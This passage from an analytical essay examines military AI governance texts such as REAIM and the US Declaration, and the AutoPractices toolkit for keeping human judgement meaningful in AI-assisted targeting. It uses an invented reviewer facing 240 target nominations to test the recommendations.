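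The law, which is binding, may therefore prohibit an arrangement that the principles leave open, but it doesn't specify in advance how many reviewers a planner must employ. Liivoja says the best general legal statement may be that people must exercise as much control and judgement as they need to meet their obligations. Bode and Nadibaidze had already said that international law gives unclear guidance on human-machine interaction. The principles could have filled that gap, but Liivoja doubts that they do.

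### Voluntary and binding rules

Bode and Nadibaidze suspect that the ambiguity is politically useful. US officials want to "codify norms" through a political declaration, which some experts interpret as a way to promote Washington's vision in its competition with Beijing. Many other states want a binding treaty on human-machine interaction, especially in targeting. Bode and Nadibaidze argue that because no one has defined what responsible use requires, governments that prefer voluntary rules can say their own guidelines are enough.

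The texts leave open whether states should pursue a treaty. The REAIM Blueprint recognises the need for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" to governance, which suits governments that dislike treaties. It also commits participants to discuss "international normative frameworks", which keeps a treaty possible for governments that want one. Bode and Nadibaidze make a plausible case that vague wording helps the governments that dislike treaties. They don't show that anyone chose the wording for that purpose, or that clearer principles would have won more support for a treaty.

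A treaty would not necessarily be clearer either. According to Liivoja, negotiators in Geneva have considered including some of the responsible AI principles in an instrument that might become binding. He warns them against just listing a series of "-ilities" and wants them to explain each principle and how it relates to existing law. He thought the Geneva group's 2025 phrase, "context-specific human control and judgment", needed further clarification. But Bode told the June 2026 meeting that the Geneva draft contained specific measures that appeared designed to stop human judgement from becoming nominal. That draft concerns autonomous weapons, so even a strong version might not help the reviewer with 240 nominations.

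A precise voluntary standard could therefore do more for her than a vague treaty, provided that her military follows it. But a government can drop a voluntary standard more easily than binding law when its priorities change, as the stalled US Declaration shows.

### From principle to practice

In 2024 Bode and Nadibaidze also complained that the guidelines might not provide a concrete path to implementation. This was somewhat harsh even then, because NATO had planned test centres to develop best practices and promised risk or impact assessments before deployment. Signatories of the US Declaration had also promised to implement its measures and release "appropriate information" about how they did it. But none of this would give a headquarters guidance on how to organise the work of people and software, and the Declaration's signatories have since stopped meeting.

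The Pathways to Action addresses more of this complaint than any earlier text. Governments wrote in the preamble that it was time to take steps towards "operationalization", and REAIM recommends several that apply to the reviewer's situation. Militaries should involve relevant personnel in development and testing, and give users a structured period of training and familiarisation before operations begin. They should also keep audit trails, report incidents, and ensure accountability through doctrine, procedures and interface design. An audit trail could at least show an investigator that the reviewer approved 240 targets at two minutes each.

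The 2026 REAIM text meets much of the criticism about process, but it is again weak on the interaction between people and systems and sets no standard for good interaction. In the most direct reference to the subject, REAIM invites companies and others to deal early with problems in interface design and in how people and systems work together. Companies can design a screen that displays uncertainty or makes it easy to reject a recommendation, but they don't decide how many nominations a commander sends to one person.

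### How practice fills the gap

In her note for the Global Commission, Bode distinguishes legal norms, which range from treaties to voluntary declarations, from social norms, which are often unwritten understandings of what is appropriate. She considers the commitment to human control a soft legal norm because governments have made it so often. But its practical requirements are unclear, and she argues that militaries settle them through the systems they design and use. She had warned in her CIGI brief that, without regulation from above, people may come to accept weak forms of human agency as "appropriate" and "normal".

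In the invented example, this could happen without anyone deciding that it should. During a busy month, reviewers at one headquarters spend two minutes on each target. The procurement office then orders software to match that pace, instructors train new reviewers to work at that speed, and an allied military copies the arrangement because it seems to work. After a few years, a reviewer who asks for ten minutes looks slow. Bode stresses that the present norm also emerged unintentionally, from choices that various states made over decades.

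The argument began in AutoNorms, the project that CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, credits with the finding. The case studies behind it show what militaries build and, less fully, what they do, but not whether they consider it appropriate. A navy may give its crew only seconds to decide because it sees no other way to stop a missile, and still regard the arrangement as a regrettable exception. To tell whether militaries accept such arrangements or only consider them necessary, researchers would need to know how officers justify them and whether they keep them when they have the time and staff to do better.

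The principles' vague wording can't have started the trend towards automation in air defence, which began decades before the oldest of the five texts, though it may have done little to stop it. A precise rule might not stop it either, if units under pressure treated the rule as a formality. But if practice creates norms, militaries can also raise the standard by changing what they do, without waiting for a treaty. AutoPractices set out to help them do this.

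## What the researchers recommend

The researchers want to give the responsible AI principles practical content without replacing them. In the January 2026 toolkit, the AutoPractices Project calls its approach "complementary" to what governments do. If designers, instructors and commanders decide in practice what "appropriate" involvement means, researchers can try to influence them directly. The team also saw little alternative, because it didn't expect governments to agree on more detailed rules soon.

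The advice comes from several projects. Bode wrote the CIGI brief in HuMach's first months. Her May 2025 note for the Global Commission and the 2025 submission to the UN came from AutoNorms. The most concrete advice comes from AutoPractices. HuMach itself aims to identify what the University of Southern Denmark calls "governance demands", and has until July 2028 to do so.

### Four steps for governments and militaries

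In the CIGI brief, Bode proposes four preliminary steps:

1. Militaries acknowledge that working with AI doesn't simply add machine strengths to human ones, including in planning documents that speak of "human-machine teaming".
2. They map how people and AI systems share decisions in each function, and watch whether the balance is moving towards the machine.
3. Political leaders and militaries judge which of these arrangements they find acceptable, possibly with different thresholds for different levels of risk.
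4. They use that judgement to write principles and practical guidelines, and train everyone who works with AI.

Governments have largely agreed on principles first and are now trying to work out what they require. Bode recommends the opposite order, which would have given diplomats a list of real arrangements to consult when they chose a word like "appropriate".

The second step is the hardest to carry out. Bode gives no rule for placing a practice on her spectrum, so two officers could map the same headquarters differently. They would need a measure, such as the share of target nominations that someone checks properly against other intelligence. For the invented reviewer who receives 240 nominations and has time to check 48, that share is 20%. If it had been 60% a year earlier, her commanders would know which way they were moving along the spectrum.

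In the May 2025 note, Bode repeats the mapping and the judgement and adds two recommendations. One is to specify what each person in the process is meant to achieve. She lists five goals from the international debate: keeping someone accountable, correcting the system's errors, acting as a fail-safe in an emergency, deliberately slowing decisions down, and protecting human dignity. She says governments should assign these goals to particular groups of people across the lifecycle.

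This matters in practice because the goals require different jobs. Someone who corrects errors needs time to examine each nomination, while someone who acts as a fail-safe has to watch the whole system and have the authority to stop it. A reviewer working through a long list can hardly do both.

Bode also recommends using what researchers in human-computer interaction have learned from other safety-critical systems. The AutoPractices team later named healthcare and transport as fields to learn from. Some of the lessons won't transfer, because a hospital doesn't normally face an enemy trying to deceive its software, and it can usually find out whether a diagnosis was right.

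The AutoNorms team asked states to map "problematic" practices as well as good ones, and to look at other militaries' practices besides their own. A collection of good practices would not show, for example, that reviewers somewhere had become used to spending two minutes on each target. But militaries have little reason to publish their harmful practices. AutoPractices only partly followed this advice. Its survey asked experts to name three activities that harm human agency, but its toolkit catalogues good practices and mentions harmful ones only in passing, such as interfaces that nudge users towards one option.

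### How AutoPractices made its toolkit

The Center for War Studies (2026) published the toolkit on 12 January 2026. Its 49 contributors were experts in politics and ethics, technology, law, military affairs and civil society. Between October 2024 and March 2025, the team ran an open-ended survey and interviewed some of the experts. The interim *Map of Practices* (2025), prepared by Nadibaidze and Bode, groups the answers into eight themes, including testing, training and the option for a person to intervene. Twenty-one contributors discussed a draft of the map at two workshops in May and June 2025, one online and one in Odense, and the team later asked them to comment on a draft of the toolkit.

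The workshops also used a scenario about a swarm of uncrewed underwater vehicles. Participants had to decide, for example, whether the vehicles should select which data the operators see or send them everything. Selection spares operators from overload but gives the software more influence over what they know, while sending everything could delay the data. Participants also had to decide whether an operator could teach the swarm during a mission that an object was harmless, or whether any such change had to be tested first. The scenario has no correct answers and was meant to make experts explain what they would give up.

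The finished toolkit contains 54 sets of practices, arranged by nine lifecycle stages plus a group that applies throughout. Eleven belong to the stage before development begins and only six to the two stages of operational use. This fits the first of the team's four main recommendations:

- Set boundaries early, for example on where, for how long and against what types of target a military may use a system.
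- Keep feedback moving between users, developers and everyone else involved.
- Educate and train people at every stage, including policymakers and developers.
- Adopt a concrete plan for putting the practices into effect, starting with a review of the organisation's resources and current habits.

The early boundaries resemble the kind of control defended by Wood, who was one of the contributors. The team accepts that defence organisations already apply many of the practices to other equipment. That should make the practices easier to adopt, but it also means much of the toolkit is a reminder of existing good practice.

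### From procurement to use

During procurement, the AutoPractices team wants officials to ask future users how much human intervention the work requires. It also wants them to check that a supplier's priorities haven't displaced the military's objectives, and to avoid depending on one company where possible. Before ordering software that sends the invented reviewer a nomination every two minutes, a buyer who consulted her would learn that she needs ten minutes to check each one properly.

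Testers should test the interface with users to see, in one contributor's words, "how well human users can understand and interact with it". Software that gets 95% of its nominations right might do well in a technical test but fail a test with users if they can't tell which 5% are wrong. The team also recommends independent audits and warns buyers not to rely solely on test results from suppliers or allies. Testers must be free to conclude that the military should not deploy the system.

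The researchers recommend that training include continuous practice in cross-checking the system's outputs, so that users don't become complacent or lose their own skills. Exercises should cover ambiguous cases and outright failures. The team considers training on how people interact with AI particularly vital for senior decision-makers. These recommendations are more specific than the US Declaration, whose signatories promise training that reduces the risk of automation bias but don't describe that training.

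For operational use, the team recommends that planners decide before development how much human intervention each level of risk requires. They can, for example, limit the overall speed of decision-making. Commanders and operators can then slow the system down, override it or switch it off, reduce the tempo through "tactical patience", or have several operators review a targeting decision. The team also recommends logging the targeting process and collecting data on malfunctions, as flight recorders do in civil aviation.

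### Bode's two proposals to the UN

On 16 June 2026, at the UN meeting on military AI in Geneva, Bode presented two measures from AutoPractices. The first would connect people who use a system with those who worked on it earlier. Users should be able to compare its outputs with other intelligence, challenge them and report problems back. She added that this depends on the organisation being open to feedback, which is difficult in a hierarchy where a junior analyst may have to tell a commander that the system's output is unreliable.

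The second measure is consistent record-keeping, which would pass knowledge, concerns and information about risks along the chain of command and show how particular people or teams had used the system.

### What would change for the reviewer

The invented example can be used to compare these measures with others from the toolkit. Suppose again that 12 of the 240 nominations are wrong and that the reviewer approves whatever she has no time to check and, generously, that a ten-minute check finds every mistake.

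| Measure | Nominations properly checked in one shift | Mistakes approved without a proper check |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 48 | about 10 |
| Right to challenge outputs, but no extra time | 48 | about 10 |
| Full records | 48 or fewer | about 10 |
| Interface that halves the time for a check | 96 | about 7 |
| Five reviewers who divide the list | 240 | none |
| Slower tempo, with only checked nominations going forward | 48 | none, but 192 nominations wait |

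The right to challenge an output lets the reviewer reject the two or three bad nominations she is likely to find among the 48 she examines. She has no grounds for challenging the nominations she doesn't examine. Bode says that users should have the opportunity to cross-check, which implies time to do it, but she doesn't say how much.

Reporting mistakes to developers could help later shifts. If the developers used the reports to halve the error rate, a list of 240 would contain six mistakes instead of twelve. But they would learn slowly from a reviewer who finds only two or three mistakes a day.

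The AutoPractices team acknowledges that documentation alone "does not mitigate risks". It leads to a change only when someone with authority reads it and, for instance, sends four more reviewers. Keeping records could even make things slightly worse. If the reviewer spent 30 seconds writing up each nomination, she would lose two hours and have time for only 36 checks. Automatic logging would avoid this.

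A log that contains only the reviewer's name and the time of each approval makes her easy to blame. If it also shows who set the pace and decided on the staffing, an investigator can find the people who could have changed those conditions.

Extra reviewers and a slower tempo have the largest effect in the example. Both are in the toolkit, but neither was among Bode's two proposals in Geneva. The toolkit's wording on review by several operators also needs care. Five people can give every nomination one proper check if they divide the list, but two proper checks of each would take 80 hours of work, or ten reviewers. If two people spend only two minutes each on the same target, the headquarters gets two rushed opinions, and both reviewers may trust the software too much.

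A better interface is a partial remedy. The team suggests showing users the data points that led the software to select a target, which might help them check the selection faster. The display might also make a wrong selection more convincing, so testers would have to measure whether users catch more mistakes with it than without it.

### Limits of the recommendations

The toolkit sets no threshold for time or workload, so a ministry could adopt much of it and still decide that two minutes is enough time. The team leaves these details to each organisation because it sees no single solution that suits every system and context. That is reasonable, but the toolkit's language is sometimes as vague as that of the principles, as in "appropriate" levels of documentation and "appropriate" calibration of trust.

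The toolkit improves on the principles by specifying who should make which decisions, and when. But none of the 54 sets of practices directly calls for militaries to measure how long a proper check takes and staff the work accordingly, though the material on user testing and limits on speed comes close.

The 54 practices are also untested as a package. The toolkit marks which elements of human agency each one supports, but these marks are expert judgements, not measurements of effect. The workshop scenario collected opinions about design choices, not data on performance. A trial could give teams the same simulated nominations, some deliberately wrong, and compare how many mistakes they caught and how long they took with and without the practices. This was probably too much to expect of a 19-month project. Until someone runs such a trial, a military with a limited budget can't tell which practices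 to adopt first.

The choice of contributors is another limit. The team approached people for their expertise, but taking part was voluntary, and officers who think human checks already take too much time may have been less likely to accept. The team says in the *Map of Practices* that it published no breakdown by profession because contributors might not agree with its categories. As a result, readers can't tell how many had operational experience. The group also included Denise Garcia, one of HuMach's outside collaborators. The team reports a consensus around the practices, but the team started from the assumption that human agency should be strengthened, so agreement on that point is weak evidence for it.

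Adoption is voluntary, and the team assumes that the people involved act in good faith. A government that wants a human signature mainly for appearances doesn't have to change. Willing governments may also struggle, because many militaries buy finished products and so can't easily involve their users in early design. The toolkit also leaves out the help that poorer militaries would need to build up staff and expertise.

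Finally, many of the practices take time. The team argues that human agency is strategically useful because it helps operations achieve their goals lawfully, but the team doesn't estimate how many targets a military would miss, or how much more danger its own forces would face, if it acted more slowly. These effects will vary greatly, and a headquarters planning strikes for the next day can often wait for a second opinion. Where staff are available, a commander can also assign more people instead of allowing more time, as the five reviewers show.

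### Evidence of uptake

The best-documented link to an official body is with the Global Commission (GC REAIM). In its report *Responsible by Design* (2025), the commissioners acknowledge that policy notes by their expert advisers, Bode among them, "informed aspects" of the report. They don't credit her with particular recommendations there, and they take sole responsibility for the conclusions. Garcia and Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez helped to draft the report and also contributed to the toolkit, so either document could have influenced the other.

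Similar wording is poor evidence of influence in this field. The commission's phrase "informed human agency" resembles Bode's wording, but other researchers were already using the concept. In January 2023, before the first REAIM summit, the DILEMA project at the Asser Institute in The Hague argued in a statement that the concept of human agency describes the relationship between people and AI better than meaningful human control does. Klaudia Klonowska, one of the statement's six authors, later contributed to the AutoPractices toolkit.

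NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, before AutoPractices had sent out its first survey, so the survey results could not have influenced it. Governments presented the Pathways to Action in A Coruña less than four weeks after the toolkit appeared, which left little time for the finished version to affect the text. Bode presented the recommendations to UN diplomats in a speech in June 2026, but that does not show that any government accepted them.

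According to CORDIS, the project's contributors are still spreading the toolkit and raising awareness of it. Evidence of adoption would include a military doctrine that cites the toolkit, a contract that requires interface tests with users, or a headquarters that adds reviewers after comparing its practices with the list.
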